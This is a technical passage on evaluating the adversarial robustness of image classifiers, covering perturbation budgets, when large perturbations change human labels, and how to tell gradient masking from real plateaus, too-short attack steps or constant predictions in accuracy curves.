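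A smaller budget avoids this error but may leave the model too sensitive. Replacing the goldfinch with a pineapple took an ℓ2 perturbation of 19. If random noise with a norm of 25 still leaves the goldfinch visible, a model robust only up to 18 may misclassify the noisy image, while one robust up to 25 must call the pineapple a goldfinch. No single budget ensures the right answer in both cases, because the pineapple image is closer to the original in ℓ2 distance than the noisy goldfinch is.

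A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification task. If a measure always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled example, and the label would always match the one people give.

The researchers altered MNIST digits so that people would read them differently, to show that the problem arises in practice. Their automated method took a test digit, looked for the nearest training image of another class after small rotations and shifts, and used that image to guide the perturbation. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand in a program that kept every change within the budget. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered, and almost never disagreed on the unaltered ones. The table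 gives the share of altered digits to which at least 70% of judges gave the same new label.

| ℓ∞ budget | Automated method | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is large enough to change the labels of some images, and a patient person can change most labels at 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a model by Zhang and colleagues (2019) with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time. It agreed with people on 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on only 12% of those edited by hand. Agreement was low because the model almost always kept the original label, while people often chose a new one. The certificate is still mathematically correct, since it guarantees that the model keeps the original label within the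 budget, but that label was wrong for most of the hand-edited digits.

Other robust models made the same mistake. On the automatically generated examples at 0.4 that people had relabelled, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, while Binary-ABS, a defence with a reported accuracy of 60% under attack at that budget, agreed 8% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also adversarially trained a series of models at ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the training budget grew. Even models trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. The undefended network is hardly a better classifier overall, because tiny perturbations that don't change the correct label still fool it.

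These results are compatible with the limits set by the distances between classes, which allow an accuracy of at least 95% on the MNIST training images at 0.4. If every pixel is pure black or white, a classifier can undo any perturbation smaller than 0.5 by rounding each value to 0 or 1. Rounding would erase a stroke with a brightness of 0.4 on a black background, but people see such a stroke clearly, and it can turn a 3 into an 8. The dataset contains no digits with half-bright strokes like this, so a classifier can ignore them without losing accuracy on it.

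Tramèr and colleagues explain how training finds such classifiers with a model of two features. The true class z is −1 or 1, and people judge by the feature x₁ = z/2. A second feature, x₂, has nothing to do with the meaning of the image, but in the training data it usually equals z:

$$P(x_2 = z) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{1+\alpha}\right)$$

If α is 0.1, x₂ gives the right class about 95% of the time. An attacker needs a perturbation of more than 0.5 to reverse the sign of x₁, and more than 1 to reverse the sign of x₂. A classifier that uses only x₂ therefore keeps about 95% accuracy at a budget of 0.99, nearly twice the budget at which people's labels can change. Adversarial training at that budget rewards the classifier for relying on x₂, which is the wrong feature. On MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a similar feature. It helps predict whether a digit is an 8 and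 survives perturbations of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes an 8.

If the designer knows that a feature is irrelevant, varying it in the training data can discourage the model from using it. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST models on digits that the attacker could rotate and shift slightly as well as perturb. These models agreed with people more often than those trained without rotations and shifts, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

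They suspect that some CIFAR-10 defences have the same fault, and give Shaeiri and colleagues' training at 32/255 as a possible example. In support, they cite findings that perturbations of 25/255 can reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10 and that perturbations of 32/255 can blend one class into another. Some of the accuracy that Shaeiri and colleagues gained at 32/255 may therefore come from answers that people would call wrong.

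### Training a model to respond to some changes and not others

Addepalli and colleagues tried to train models for larger budgets without forcing them to keep labels that no longer fit. They divided the perturbed images within a budget into an Oracle-Invariant set, which people would still give the original label, and an Oracle-Sensitive set, which they would not. Ideally, a model would keep its prediction on the first set and match people's new label on the second, with no requirement for images that people cannot label. On CIFAR-10 they aimed for this at 16/255, where some attacked images look partly changed and others do not. They considered robustness at 32/255 irrelevant in practice because many images have changed class at that budget.

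Asking people to sort images during training would be too slow, so they let the type of attack decide. They treat large perturbations computed from a robust model's gradients as Oracle-Sensitive, because these tend to make the image resemble another class. They treat perturbations from Square and RayS, two gradient-free attacks, as Oracle-Invariant. Those attacks need 5,000 to 10,000 queries per image, too many for training, so they substitute PGD with a different objective:

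$$\max_\delta \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x+\delta)$$

LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing a network's internal responses to them. Giving LPIPS a larger weight λ in the attack favours perturbations that fool the model while changing the image's appearance less. An adversarially trained network's responses separated perturbations that change an image's true label from those that don't, but an ordinary network's did not. Addepalli and colleagues therefore computed LPIPS with a weight-averaged copy of the model they were training.

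The budget starts at 4/255 and grows to 16/255. Up to 12/255, training is close to the standard method. Above that, it alternates between two kinds of update. For an Oracle-Invariant image, the model learns to give the same probabilities as for the unaltered image. For an Oracle-Sensitive image, it learns to match a mixture:

$$\text{target} = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha) f(x+\hat\delta)$$

Here f gives the model's probabilities for each class, and δ̂ is a perturbation at a budget of 16/255 or more. The weight α falls from 1 to 0.8 during this phase. Suppose the model gives an unaltered image of a frog 90% for "frog" and 5% for "deer", and gives the strongly perturbed version 20% and 70%. With α at 0.8, the target is 76% for "frog" and 18% for "deer". The model is still trained to give the original label the highest probability, but a lower one than it gives for the unaltered image.

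The table compares the result with those of other training methods on CIFAR-10, using the same type of network. GAMA is a strong gradient-based attack, and Addepalli and colleagues expect it to produce Oracle-Sensitive images at 16/255. AWP is a variant of adversarial training that also perturbs the model's weights.

| Training method | Unaltered images | GAMA, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
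|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 81.12% | 49.03% | 15.77% | 26.47% |
| PGD at 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.66% | 26.73% | 32.25% |
| AWP at 8/255 | 80.47% | 50.06% | 19.66% | 28.51% |
| Their method | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |
| Their method without LPIPS or the mixture | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% | 32.01% |

PGD training at 16/255 ranks first in both columns for 16/255, although it misclassifies more than a third of unaltered images. The last two rows isolate the effect of separating the two kinds of perturbation. The separation raised accuracy by 3 points on unaltered images and by about 1 point at 8/255, but lowered it by 2 points against GAMA at 16/255. That loss is harmless if the GAMA images really have changed class. But accuracy against Square also fell slightly, so the separation did not make the model more robust to the large perturbations that are supposed to preserve the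 label.

Nobody checked the assignment of attacks to the two sets against human labels. The training target for Oracle-Sensitive images also comes from the model's own predictions, so training will reinforce any mistakes the model makes on them. The results show a better balance between accuracy on unaltered and attacked images, which is only indirect evidence that the model agrees with people more often.

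### Two uses of large budgets

Accuracy at a large budget can reward the wrong behaviour in a defence. Suppose an attacker with a budget of 32/255 can change the class that people see in 60% of a set of images. A model that always agreed with people would have at most 40% robust accuracy at that budget. A model with 55% must be keeping the original label on at least 15% of the images after people see a different class in them. At budgets large enough to change the class people see, the better model can therefore have the lower accuracy curve.

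Large budgets are still useful for testing the attack, because an attack succeeds whenever the model's output differs from the original label. If PGD turns an image of a cat into one of a dog and the model classifies it as a dog, people would not consider this a mistake, but PGD has still crossed the decision boundary. Replacing the image with one of another class also counts as a success under the rule about unbounded attacks.

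When PGD fails at a large budget, it may have missed a perturbation that changes the model's answer, or the model may be so insensitive that none exists. To help distinguish these cases, an evaluator can perturb images so that their true labels change, without using the model's gradients, and test the model on them, as Tramèr and colleagues did on MNIST. If the model changes its answer on one of these images at a budget where PGD failed on the same original, PGD missed a perturbation that works. If the model keeps its original answers on all of them, it may be too insensitive, though other perturbations within the budget could still change its answer.

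## What a plateau can mean

When accuracy stays level while the budget grows, evaluators often put it down to gradient masking. That conclusion rests on three claims:

- The attack fooled the model on few or no additional images as the budget grew.
- Many of the surviving images do have adversarial examples within the larger budget, so the true curve falls where the measured curve does not.
- The attack missed those examples because the model's gradients misled it, and not because of its settings.

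A plateau in the measured curve shows only that the attack found no new adversarial examples as the budget grew, which does not establish gradient masking. The images still classified correctly may have no adversarial examples in that range, either because the decision boundary is farther away from all of them or because the model gives every input the same label. Or the attack may have missed adversarial examples for a reason unrelated to the model, such as steps too short to reach the edge of the permitted region.

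### A real gap in the distances

Thresholding can produce a true plateau on MNIST. On pure black and white images, a classifier that first rounds every pixel value to 0 or 1 has the same accuracy at a budget of 0.49 as at zero. Above 0.5, the attacker can produce any black and white image, and accuracy drops to zero. Real MNIST digits also contain some grey pixels, and an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can push a value of 0.45 over the threshold. The true curve for real digits therefore slopes down slightly before it drops.

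The gradient of this classifier is zero almost everywhere, so PGD never leaves its starting point. At budgets below 0.5, this barely weakens the attack, because almost no adversarial examples exist. Above 0.5, every image has an adversarial example, but PGD still has no direction to follow, and the only pixels it flips are those its random start happens to flip. The plateau is therefore real below 0.5 and false above it, even though the gradients are zero in both ranges, so an evaluator cannot use zero gradients to tell which kind of plateau it is.

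Adversarial training leads to something similar. According to *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues does not perform much better than simple rounding of the input. Tramèr and Boneh, in the full version of *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), inspected the threshold filters in the first layer of such a model and found two kinds:

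$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha(x-0.3)) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha(x-0.7))$$

With the training budget of 0.3, an attacker can move a black pixel anywhere from 0 to 0.3 and a white pixel anywhere from 0.7 to 1. If a later layer subtracts the second filter's output from the first's, the result is 0 for every black pixel and 0.4α for every white one, whatever the attacker does. Two filters are therefore enough to remove the whole perturbation from a pure black and white image.

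### Certified plateaus

A certificate can prove that a gap is real, which failed attacks cannot do, however many there are. Since the true curve never rises, a certificate at one budget also covers every smaller budget. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports a verified error of 8.05% on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, so the model's true curve stays at or above 91.95% from 0 to 0.3. The model by Zhang and colleagues (2019) has a certified accuracy of 87% at 0.4, so it can lose at most 13 points between 0 and 0.4. It would be wrong to take these nearly flat curves as a sign of masking.

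Interval bound propagation follows the range of possible values through the network, one layer at a time. Each pixel starts with an interval from x − ε to x + ε. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds b, the method tracks the centres μ and half-widths r of the intervals:

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

A ReLU acts on both ends of each interval. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation within the budget can change the label.

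Threshold filters make such a proof easier. At a budget of 0.3, the filter ReLU(x − 0.3) maps every value a perturbed black pixel can take to 0, so no uncertainty from that pixel spreads to later layers.

The method can also fail on a robust model. With α equal to 1, a white pixel at a budget of 0.3 gives outputs of 0.4 to 0.7 from the lower threshold and 0 to 0.3 from the higher one. Their difference is always 0.4, but interval arithmetic treats the outputs as independent and gives a range of 0.1 to 0.7. Gowal and colleagues deal with this by training the network to keep its intervals tight, then computing the reported error with an exact solver limited to ten minutes per image. If the solver runs out of time and a looser method also fails, they count the image as an error, so the 8.05% may be too high.

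Proofs of robustness are useful because an attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. On one small network, 200 PGD steps with ten restarts found no adversarial example for an image of an 8 at a budget of 0.1, but an exhaustive search found a perturbed version that the network classified as a 2.

Certificates help much less on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues reported a verified error of 67.96% at 8/255, the usual training budget, so they could certify only about 32% of the images. The CLEVER score, which estimates the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, is not a reliable substitute. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* shows that the score is not a true lower bound and that masking can inflate it, just as masking can make an attack fail.

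### An attack that cannot use its budget

Suppose PGD takes T steps of size α, starting from the unaltered image. However large the budget, it can change a pixel value by at most

$$\min(\varepsilon,\; T\alpha)$$

An attack that takes ten steps of 2/255 can perturb an input by at most 20/255. At any larger budget, the projection has no effect, so the attack computes the same gradients and takes the same steps. A test at 64/255 therefore repeats the test at 20/255 and gives exactly the same accuracy.

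| Budget (in 255ths) | Farthest change after ten steps of 2 | Steps of 2 needed to cross the permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 32 | 20 | 32 |
| 64 | 20 | 64 |

The last column matters because PGD may start near one edge of the allowed range, or move in the wrong direction at first, and then need to reach the other edge. A random start also makes the plateau less exact. At a budget of 64/255, a pixel value can start up to 64/255 from its original, but the gradient can then move it only 20/255. Increasing the budget therefore mostly adds random noise, which is a much weaker attack than a directed perturbation of the same size.

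Scaling the step size with the budget lets an attack use the full budget, but the attack may still run for too few steps. Räber and colleagues set the step size to a quarter of the budget by default, and in their tests of a compression defence called CRDR, accuracy was generally lower with 400 steps than with ten.

An evaluator can detect steps that were too short without running a new attack, by recording the largest change to each surviving image. If that change equals Tα (the number of steps times the step size) and is below the budget, the attack ran out of steps. If it is well below both Tα and the budget, either the gradients were zero or successive steps cancelled out. Longer steps may not help then, and either masking or a real gap could still explain the plateau.

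### A constant prediction

A constant classifier has a true plateau, and an accurate classifier can have one too if it falls back on a single label when images are heavily perturbed. The evaluator can check for either by counting, in each class, the images the model still classifies correctly. If a plateau at 10% consists of nearly every 8 and no other digits, a fallback label explains it better than masking, since there is no obvious reason why useless gradients would make the attack fail only on 8s. An overly insensitive model, which keeps the original label even when people see another class, can have a true plateau that includes every class.

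### Hyperprior

The plateau that Räber and colleagues found with the compression model Hyperprior is a clear case of masking. They ran a 400-step PGD attack on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and accuracy stayed within 1.4 points of the 79.20% on unaltered images at every budget up to 16/255.

Short steps cannot explain the plateau. If the step size was their usual quarter of the budget, 400 steps add up to 100 times the budget. The same attack also reduced accuracy with ordinary JPEG compression as the defence from 71.02% to 0.02% at 8/255. A constant prediction cannot explain the plateau either, because a classifier that always chose the same one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be right on about one image in a thousand.

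When random noise replaced the gradient through Hyperprior, the model classified 63 fewer images correctly at 16/255. That difference is too small to show that the real gradient was worse than random noise, but the attack clearly gained nothing from using the real gradient.

This result does not prove masking by itself. In a real gap, a random direction and the true gradient do equally badly, because neither has anything to find. To prove that the curve is false, somebody has to find the missing adversarial examples. Räber and colleagues did this with several other attacks, which on the same classifier, ResNet-50, gave the following accuracies:

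| Source of the gradient | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole defended model | 78.84% | 78.72% | 76.94% |
| The classifier alone, ignoring the compression | 48.76% | 27.16% | 6.99% |
| The whole model, treating compression as if it changed nothing | 10.94% | 3.18% | 1.96% |
| The whole model, with a substitute network for the compression | 0.98% | 0.02% | 0.00% |

The substitute is a U-Net, a common type of image-to-image network, trained to imitate the compression model. The attack runs the real defence to get a prediction but sends the gradient back through the substitute. It reduced accuracy to 0.02% at 8/255, so the true accuracy there is almost zero, and the measured plateau was about 79 points too high. Even an attacker who did not know the defence existed did far better than one who used its exact gradients. With a vision transformer as the classifier, the uninformed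 attacker reduced accuracy to 0.61% at 8/255, while the attacker with exact gradients left it at 80.25%.

An attack designed for a specific defence can still fail for the same reason as PGD. Räber and colleagues also tried to make the compression model distort its reconstructions as much as possible, which left 78.67% accuracy at 8/255. Like PGD, this attack took its gradient through the compression model.

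Sometimes an attack can get a more useful gradient from a simpler version of the defence. Räber and colleagues tested a defence that compresses each image with JPEG 50 times in a row. PGD at 8/255 reduced accuracy only from 69.92% to 67.92% when it used a gradient through all 50 rounds, but to 7.10% when it used a gradient through a single round.

### A disputed plateau

Yan, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training*, treat a high accuracy curve as evidence against masking. They added a wavelet layer, which separates coarse from fine detail, to a wide network and trained it adversarially on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. They then attacked it with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which substitutes a usable gradient for a missing one, at budgets up to 0.155 (about 40/255), five times the training budget. The model kept 47.19% accuracy,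 and they concluded that obfuscated gradients do not affect it. Addepalli and colleagues draw the same conclusion about their own defence from the opposite result, a fall to zero accuracy.

The 47.19% figure is hard to believe. The model's accuracy was 87.34% on unaltered images and 51.77% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) under APGD-T, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. If both accuracies under attack were correct, perturbations of up to 8/255 would be enough to make the model misclassify about 36% of the test images, but raising the budget by another 32/255 would add fewer than 5%. Even the model that Shaeiri and colleagues trained at 32/255 kept only 16% accuracy at that budget.

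Still, the cause may be an attack that was too weak for large budgets, rather than masking by the wavelet layer. Yan and colleagues write that the accuracy of three ordinary adversarially trained models, which have no wavelet layer, "drops near 40%" as the budget grows to 0.155. Those models start between 78% and 83%, so they end near 40% whether the phrase means a drop to 40% or by 40 points. Models of this kind usually have almost no accuracy left at such budgets. A weak attack would explain the results both with and without the wavelet layer.

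The layer itself also looks harmless. It averages four sets of wavelet coefficients, computed from each two-by-two block of values. For the Haar wavelet, which Yan and colleagues use by default, the positive and negative terms cancel for three of the four values:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(W_{LL}+W_{LH}+W_{HL}+W_{HH}) = \tfrac{1}{2}a$$

Here a is the value in one corner of the block, and which corner depends on the sign convention. The layer keeps one value in four and halves it. This operation has an exact gradient, which leaves nothing for BPDA to approximate, so BPDA offers no advantage over a well-configured PGD attack. Yan and colleagues give their attack a learning rate of 0.5 and at most 100 iterations. How far that moves a pixel depends on the pixel scale and on whether the rate multiplies the gradient or only its sign.

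The evidence at the training budget is more reassuring. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* treats a large gap between accuracy under one-step attacks and accuracy under stronger ones as an additional warning sign. It finds a very large gap for Adversarial Interpolation, a defence on which unbounded PGD also failed to reach 0%. For the wavelet model at 0.031, accuracy was 61.61% under the one-step attack and 51.77% under APGD-T, a gap of about 10 points. The gap was also about 10 points for the most similar model without wavelets. A black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs failed on 82.79% of the correctly classified images at 0.05. That corresponds to an accuracy of about 72%, so the black-box attack did not outperform the white-box ones.

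To support the claim at 0.155, Yan and colleagues would first need to run APGD-T there, as they did at 0.031. A PGD attack with several hundred steps, large enough in total to cross the permitted range, would show whether the original attack had stopped short. They could also include the ordinary adversarially trained models as controls. If the new attack breaks those models but not the wavelet model, a weak attack is no longer the likely explanation for the plateau. They would then need to test the wavelet model with a gradient-free attack and with adversarial examples transferred from the similar model without wavelets.

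Extending the curve to 0.5 would also help, because any measured accuracy much above the 10% limit there would show that the attack is still missing adversarial examples. If all of these attacks failed at 0.155, the model might really be that robust, but it would probably be keeping the original label on many images in which people see something else.

### Masking learned in training

Neither Hyperprior nor repeated JPEG compression was trained to resist PGD. Adversarial training can also produce gradient masking, as it did in the model that Shaeiri and colleagues trained with a perturbation budget of 0.5.

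Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST models against PGD-type attacks in three norms, with budgets of 0.3 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes). They trained one version on the adversarial examples from all three attacks, and another on only the most damaging example for each image. The table compares these models' accuracy on 1,000 test images under ℓ2 attacks with that of models trained in a single norm.

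| Training | PGD | Carlini and Wagner | Boundary Attack | Worst case per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 78.1% | 78.4% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| ℓ2 only | 74.7% | 74.5% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| All three attacks | 77.7% | 72.3% | 64.6% | 58.3% |
| Most damaging attack | 75.7% | 71.8% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

The ℓ∞ model is by far the least robust of the four, but PGD alone would rank it first. The Carlini and Wagner attack gives a result within half a point of PGD's on that model, but this is poor evidence of robustness because both attacks follow gradients. The error shows up under the Boundary Attack, which does not use gradients.

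Tramèr and Boneh blame the false ℓ2 result on the threshold filters that give the ℓ∞ model its real plateau, as Mądry and colleagues had tentatively done. They plotted the loss around individual images and found that it rose in sudden steps, in a direction PGD had not explored. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also found a strong correlation between such filters and weakness to attacks that use only predicted labels.

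Both models trained in all three norms also learned thresholds. Their accuracy against the worst attack in any norm was only 49.9% and 52.4%. The ℓ∞ model had a lower training loss against the gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than the models trained against those attacks. Masking was therefore the better solution by the training objective, and the models trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 alone seem to have become robust only because their training did not lead to masking.

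Masking can arise without any adversarial examples in training. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) studied a training method that protects the privacy of people in the training data. At each update, the method limits each example's gradient to length C, then adds random noise scaled by C and a factor σ. Earlier work by Tursynbek and colleagues had found that some private MNIST models resisted PGD unusually well, and interpreted this as a gain in robustness.

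Boenisch and colleagues reproduced the plateau on a small convolutional network with C at 10 and σ at 2 or 3. PGD's success rate levelled off as they raised the ℓ∞ budget towards 0.5. At a fixed budget of 0.3, it also levelled off below 100% after about ten steps. The same privacy settings produced no plateau on LeNet, a different architecture.

The Boundary Attack reversed the ranking of the models under PGD. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, it fooled the private network with σ at 2 on 98.3% of the images it had classified correctly, and the same network without private training on only 19.1%. The PGD and Boundary Attack budgets are in different norms, so the two success rates on one model are not directly comparable, but it is fair to compare different models under the same attack.

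Boenisch and colleagues traced the failure to the gradients. Compared with ordinary training, private training produced more gradients of exactly zero and made many of the others far larger. They then deliberately chose privacy settings that would cause masking. The Boundary Attack fooled the three resulting models on 81% to 95% of images at an ℓ2 budget of 1. With no limit on perturbation size, Carlini and Wagner's attack also succeeded on every image, but it needed larger perturbations than on the ordinary model. A minimum-norm attack that follows gradients would therefore have made these weak models look stronger than the ordinary one.

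### Curves that rise

If a deterministic model's measured accuracy on the same images rises with the perturbation budget, the attack has missed adversarial examples at the larger budget. A plateau suggests this but does not prove it. The rise does not show that the model's gradients caused the attack to miss them.

Large steps alone can make accuracy rise as the budget grows. Suppose an image is a single pixel with the value 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the model mislabels it only between 104 and 108, with the loss peaking at 106. PGD starts at 100 and takes steps of a quarter of the budget. With a budget of 8, it moves to 102 and then 104, where it succeeds. With a budget of 32, it succeeds on its first step, which takes it to 108. With a budget of 64, the first step takes it to 116, where the gradient points down. The next step returns it to 100, and it alternates between these two values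 until the run ends. The model's gradient is correct throughout, and more, smaller steps would let the attack succeed.

Numerical errors are another cause, and *Busting the Paper Ballot* attributes the uneven results on its voting data to them. When a model is completely confident in the correct class, the usual loss and its gradient are close to zero, and floating-point numbers may no longer represent them correctly. A modified loss solved the problem.

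Very small rises are common when an attack has no useful direction, because its results then vary by chance. Hyperprior's rise from 78.92% at 4/255 to 79.18% at 8/255 is a difference of 13 images out of 5,000. Accuracy under attack can even exceed accuracy without one. Räber and colleagues attacked a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in stages. On 100 images, accuracy was 68% without the attack and 69% under it at a budget of 8/255. The defence is randomised, so a rise of one image could occur even if the attack were working perfectly.

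The attack was not working, though. It used a substitute network like the one that had defeated Hyperprior, but Räber and colleagues suspect that the substitute could not capture how much the diffusion model's output varies from run to run. Another attack, which averaged gradients over random draws, had already reduced accuracy on this defence to 42.15% at 4/255. A failed substitute attack is no better evidence of robustness than a failed PGD attack.

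### Matching causes to tests

Checking the steps and counting the labels take almost no effort, so it makes sense to do both before building a special attack. If every attack fails and no certificate is available, the plateau remains unexplained, and the evaluator can report its accuracy only as an upper bound on robust accuracy.

| Cause of the plateau | Test | Result that identifies the cause |
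|---|---|---|
| Real gap in the distances | Certification at the far end of the plateau | Certified accuracy is close to measured accuracy |
| Steps too short or too few | More or larger steps, in proportion to the budget | Accuracy falls, and the original perturbations had stopped at Tα |
| Steps too large | More, smaller steps with the same total reach | Accuracy falls, and any rise in the curve disappears |
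| Constant prediction or fallback label | Count of surviving images by class | Nearly all survivors belong to one class |
| Useless gradients, learned in training | Random gradients, then gradient-free and transfer attacks | Random gradients do about as well as real ones, and another attack succeeds within the same budget |
| Useless gradients from a preprocessing step | Adaptive attack with a substitute or simplified gradient | Accuracy collapses |
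| Saturated confidence | A different loss function | Accuracy falls with the same budget and number of steps |

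## Why a fall to zero does not rule out masking

Some defence papers treat a robustness curve that reaches zero as a sign that the model does not mask its gradients. Addepalli and colleagues, who trained a model to respond to label-changing perturbations, ran 7-step PGD at a series of budgets on 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell steadily to zero, which they took to indicate the absence of masking. In *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) drew the same conclusion from the same test about two more defences, ACAT and DAJAT. ACAT trains against a two-step attack that takes little compute, and raises the budget as training proceeds. DAJAT also trains on more heavily altered images, for example with changed colours and contrast.

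Räber and colleagues claim only that failure at large budgets makes robustness at small ones more credible. They reason that changing the budget changes the size of the region the attack searches but does not affect masking.

### The case for the inference

The test does catch some faults. A coding error, or a preprocessing step that destroys the gradient everywhere, will usually make PGD fail at every budget, as it did on the compression model Hyperprior. If PGD reduces accuracy to zero at 64/255, the evaluator knows the attack runs and can change the model's prediction on every image.

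PGD without a random start computes its first gradient at the unaltered image, whatever the budget. If that gradient leads to an adversarial example at a budget of 64/255, it can't be entirely useless.

However, an evaluator who draws a conclusion about 8/255 has to assume that an attack that works at a large budget also finds the adversarial examples within a small one. A fall to zero shows that measured and true accuracy are equal at the large budget, since neither can go below zero, but it doesn't limit the gap between them at smaller budgets. If measured accuracy is 50% at 8/255 and zero at 64/255, true accuracy at 8/255 could be anything from 0% to 50%.

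### Why large budgets are a different test

PGD with a large budget computes its gradients outside the region that a small budget allows. With a random start and a budget of 64/255, each pixel value starts up to 64/255 from its original and has roughly a one in eight chance of starting within 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the chance that all of them start within 8/255 is practically zero. The attack's success at 64/255 is therefore weak evidence about the gradients within the 8/255 region. Without a random start, the attack computes only its first gradient inside that region, because a first step of a quarter of the budget, or 16/255, moves it outside.

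Large perturbations also need less guidance from gradients to reduce accuracy. The substitute-network attack that Räber and colleagues ran on the diffusion-based defence achieved nothing at 8/255, but at 64/255 it reduced accuracy from 63.8% to 12.0%. Random noise of the same size reduced accuracy from 61.3% to 27.0%, and Räber and colleagues concluded that the gradients carried no usable signal. The gap between 12% and 27% may mean that the gradients carried a little signal, but most of the fall needed no gradient.

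The substitute attack's estimate of 69% accuracy at 8/255 was probably far too high. PGD with gradients averaged over random draws reduced accuracy to about 20% at that budget against a lighter version of the same defence. The 20% figure comes from only 64 images, but the difference is large. An evaluator who ran the substitute attack at both budgets would have seen accuracy fall steeply and still had a useless estimate at 8/255.

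### A hidden interval

A one-pixel image shows how an accuracy curve can reach zero and still be wrong. Suppose the model mislabels the image if the attacker raises the pixel value by 3.0 to 3.2 (in units of 1/255), labels it correctly again from there up to 10, and mislabels it for every increase above 10. Lowering the value never changes the label. The loss rises gently with the pixel value, except for a narrow spike at increases of 3.0 to 3.2.

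PGD starts at the original value and takes steps of 2. With a budget of 8 it visits 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the model's label is correct at each. With a budget of 16 it continues to 10 and 12, and succeeds at 12. For a test set made up of such images, the two curves are as follows:

| Budget (in 255ths) | True accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 100% |
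| 16 | 0% | 0% |

The measured curve reaches zero, but it is 100 points too high at budgets of 4 and 8. It drops abruptly only because the permanent change occurs at the same distance for every image. If that distance varied from 5 to 30 between images, the measured curve would slope down smoothly, like that of an ordinary adversarially trained model.

A finer sweep would reveal the problem in this case. At a budget of 3.1, the projection puts PGD inside the interval, so accuracy would drop to zero there and return to 100% at 4. This works because there is only one pixel, whereas in a real image the projection would have to bring thousands of values into the right region at once.

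PGD's failure to find the interval could also be due to its step size, since steps of 0.1 would find it. If the permanent change instead lies beyond 10 in the other direction, towards darker values, and the loss rises that way, the gradient at the original image points away from the hidden interval. Smaller steps then only take PGD in the wrong direction more slowly. This is gradient masking, and the table stays exactly the same.

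Shrinking a successful perturbation doesn't help either. In the first version of the example, an evaluator who starts from the success at 12 and searches for the nearest point that still fools the model can end up at 10, after testing 6 and 9 and finding the label correct at both. Random restarts help in one dimension, where about one start in 80 lands directly in the interval with a budget of 8. In an image with 3,072 values, however, a region that covers half the permitted range of every value fills only one part in 2³⁰⁷² of the space.

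### Too few steps on CRDR

The tests that Räber and colleagues ran on CRDR show how wrong a normal-looking curve can be in practice. CRDR is a learned compression model with an adjustable realism setting. At high realism, it replaces the detail lost in compression with plausible invented texture. They put it in front of an ImageNet classifier and attacked 5,000 images with PGD, using between 10 and 400 steps. With the high-realism setting, accuracy on unaltered images was 62.02%, and accuracy under attack was:

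| PGD steps | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.08% | 36.10% | 24.36% | 13.86% |
| 50 | 38.08% | 23.30% | 10.86% | 4.06% |
| 100 | 37.12% | 20.84% | 8.86% | 2.54% |
| 200 | 36.70% | 19.94% | 7.46% | 1.84% |
| 400 | 36.92% | 19.22% | 6.46% | 1.30% |

The 10-step curve is at least 17 points too high at 4/255 and nearly four times too high at 8/255, but its shape does not suggest a problem because it falls at every budget without a plateau. The sweep over step counts revealed this error, but the sweep over budgets did not.

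The weak attack also exaggerated the benefit of realism. At 8/255, the high-realism version was 15.8 points more accurate than the low-realism version under the 10-step attack, but only 4.9 points more accurate under the 400-step attack.

The longer attack succeeds by following gradients through the same model, so the gradients were useful and ten steps were too few. That alone does not show masking. To show it, an evaluator has to find another source of attack direction that works better in the same number of steps. Räber and colleagues did this by taking the gradient from CRDR at a different realism setting from the one under attack. With 10 steps at 8/255, the high-realism version's own gradient left 24.32% accuracy, and the gradient from a less realistic setting left 21.18%. They also found that when the defence compresses an image several times, a gradient taken through fewer rounds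 works better. They accept in an appendix that CRDR "still exhibits some gradient masking", although their abstract says that masking does not explain why realistic compression is hard to attack. The 3-point difference supports modest masking, much less than Hyperprior's.

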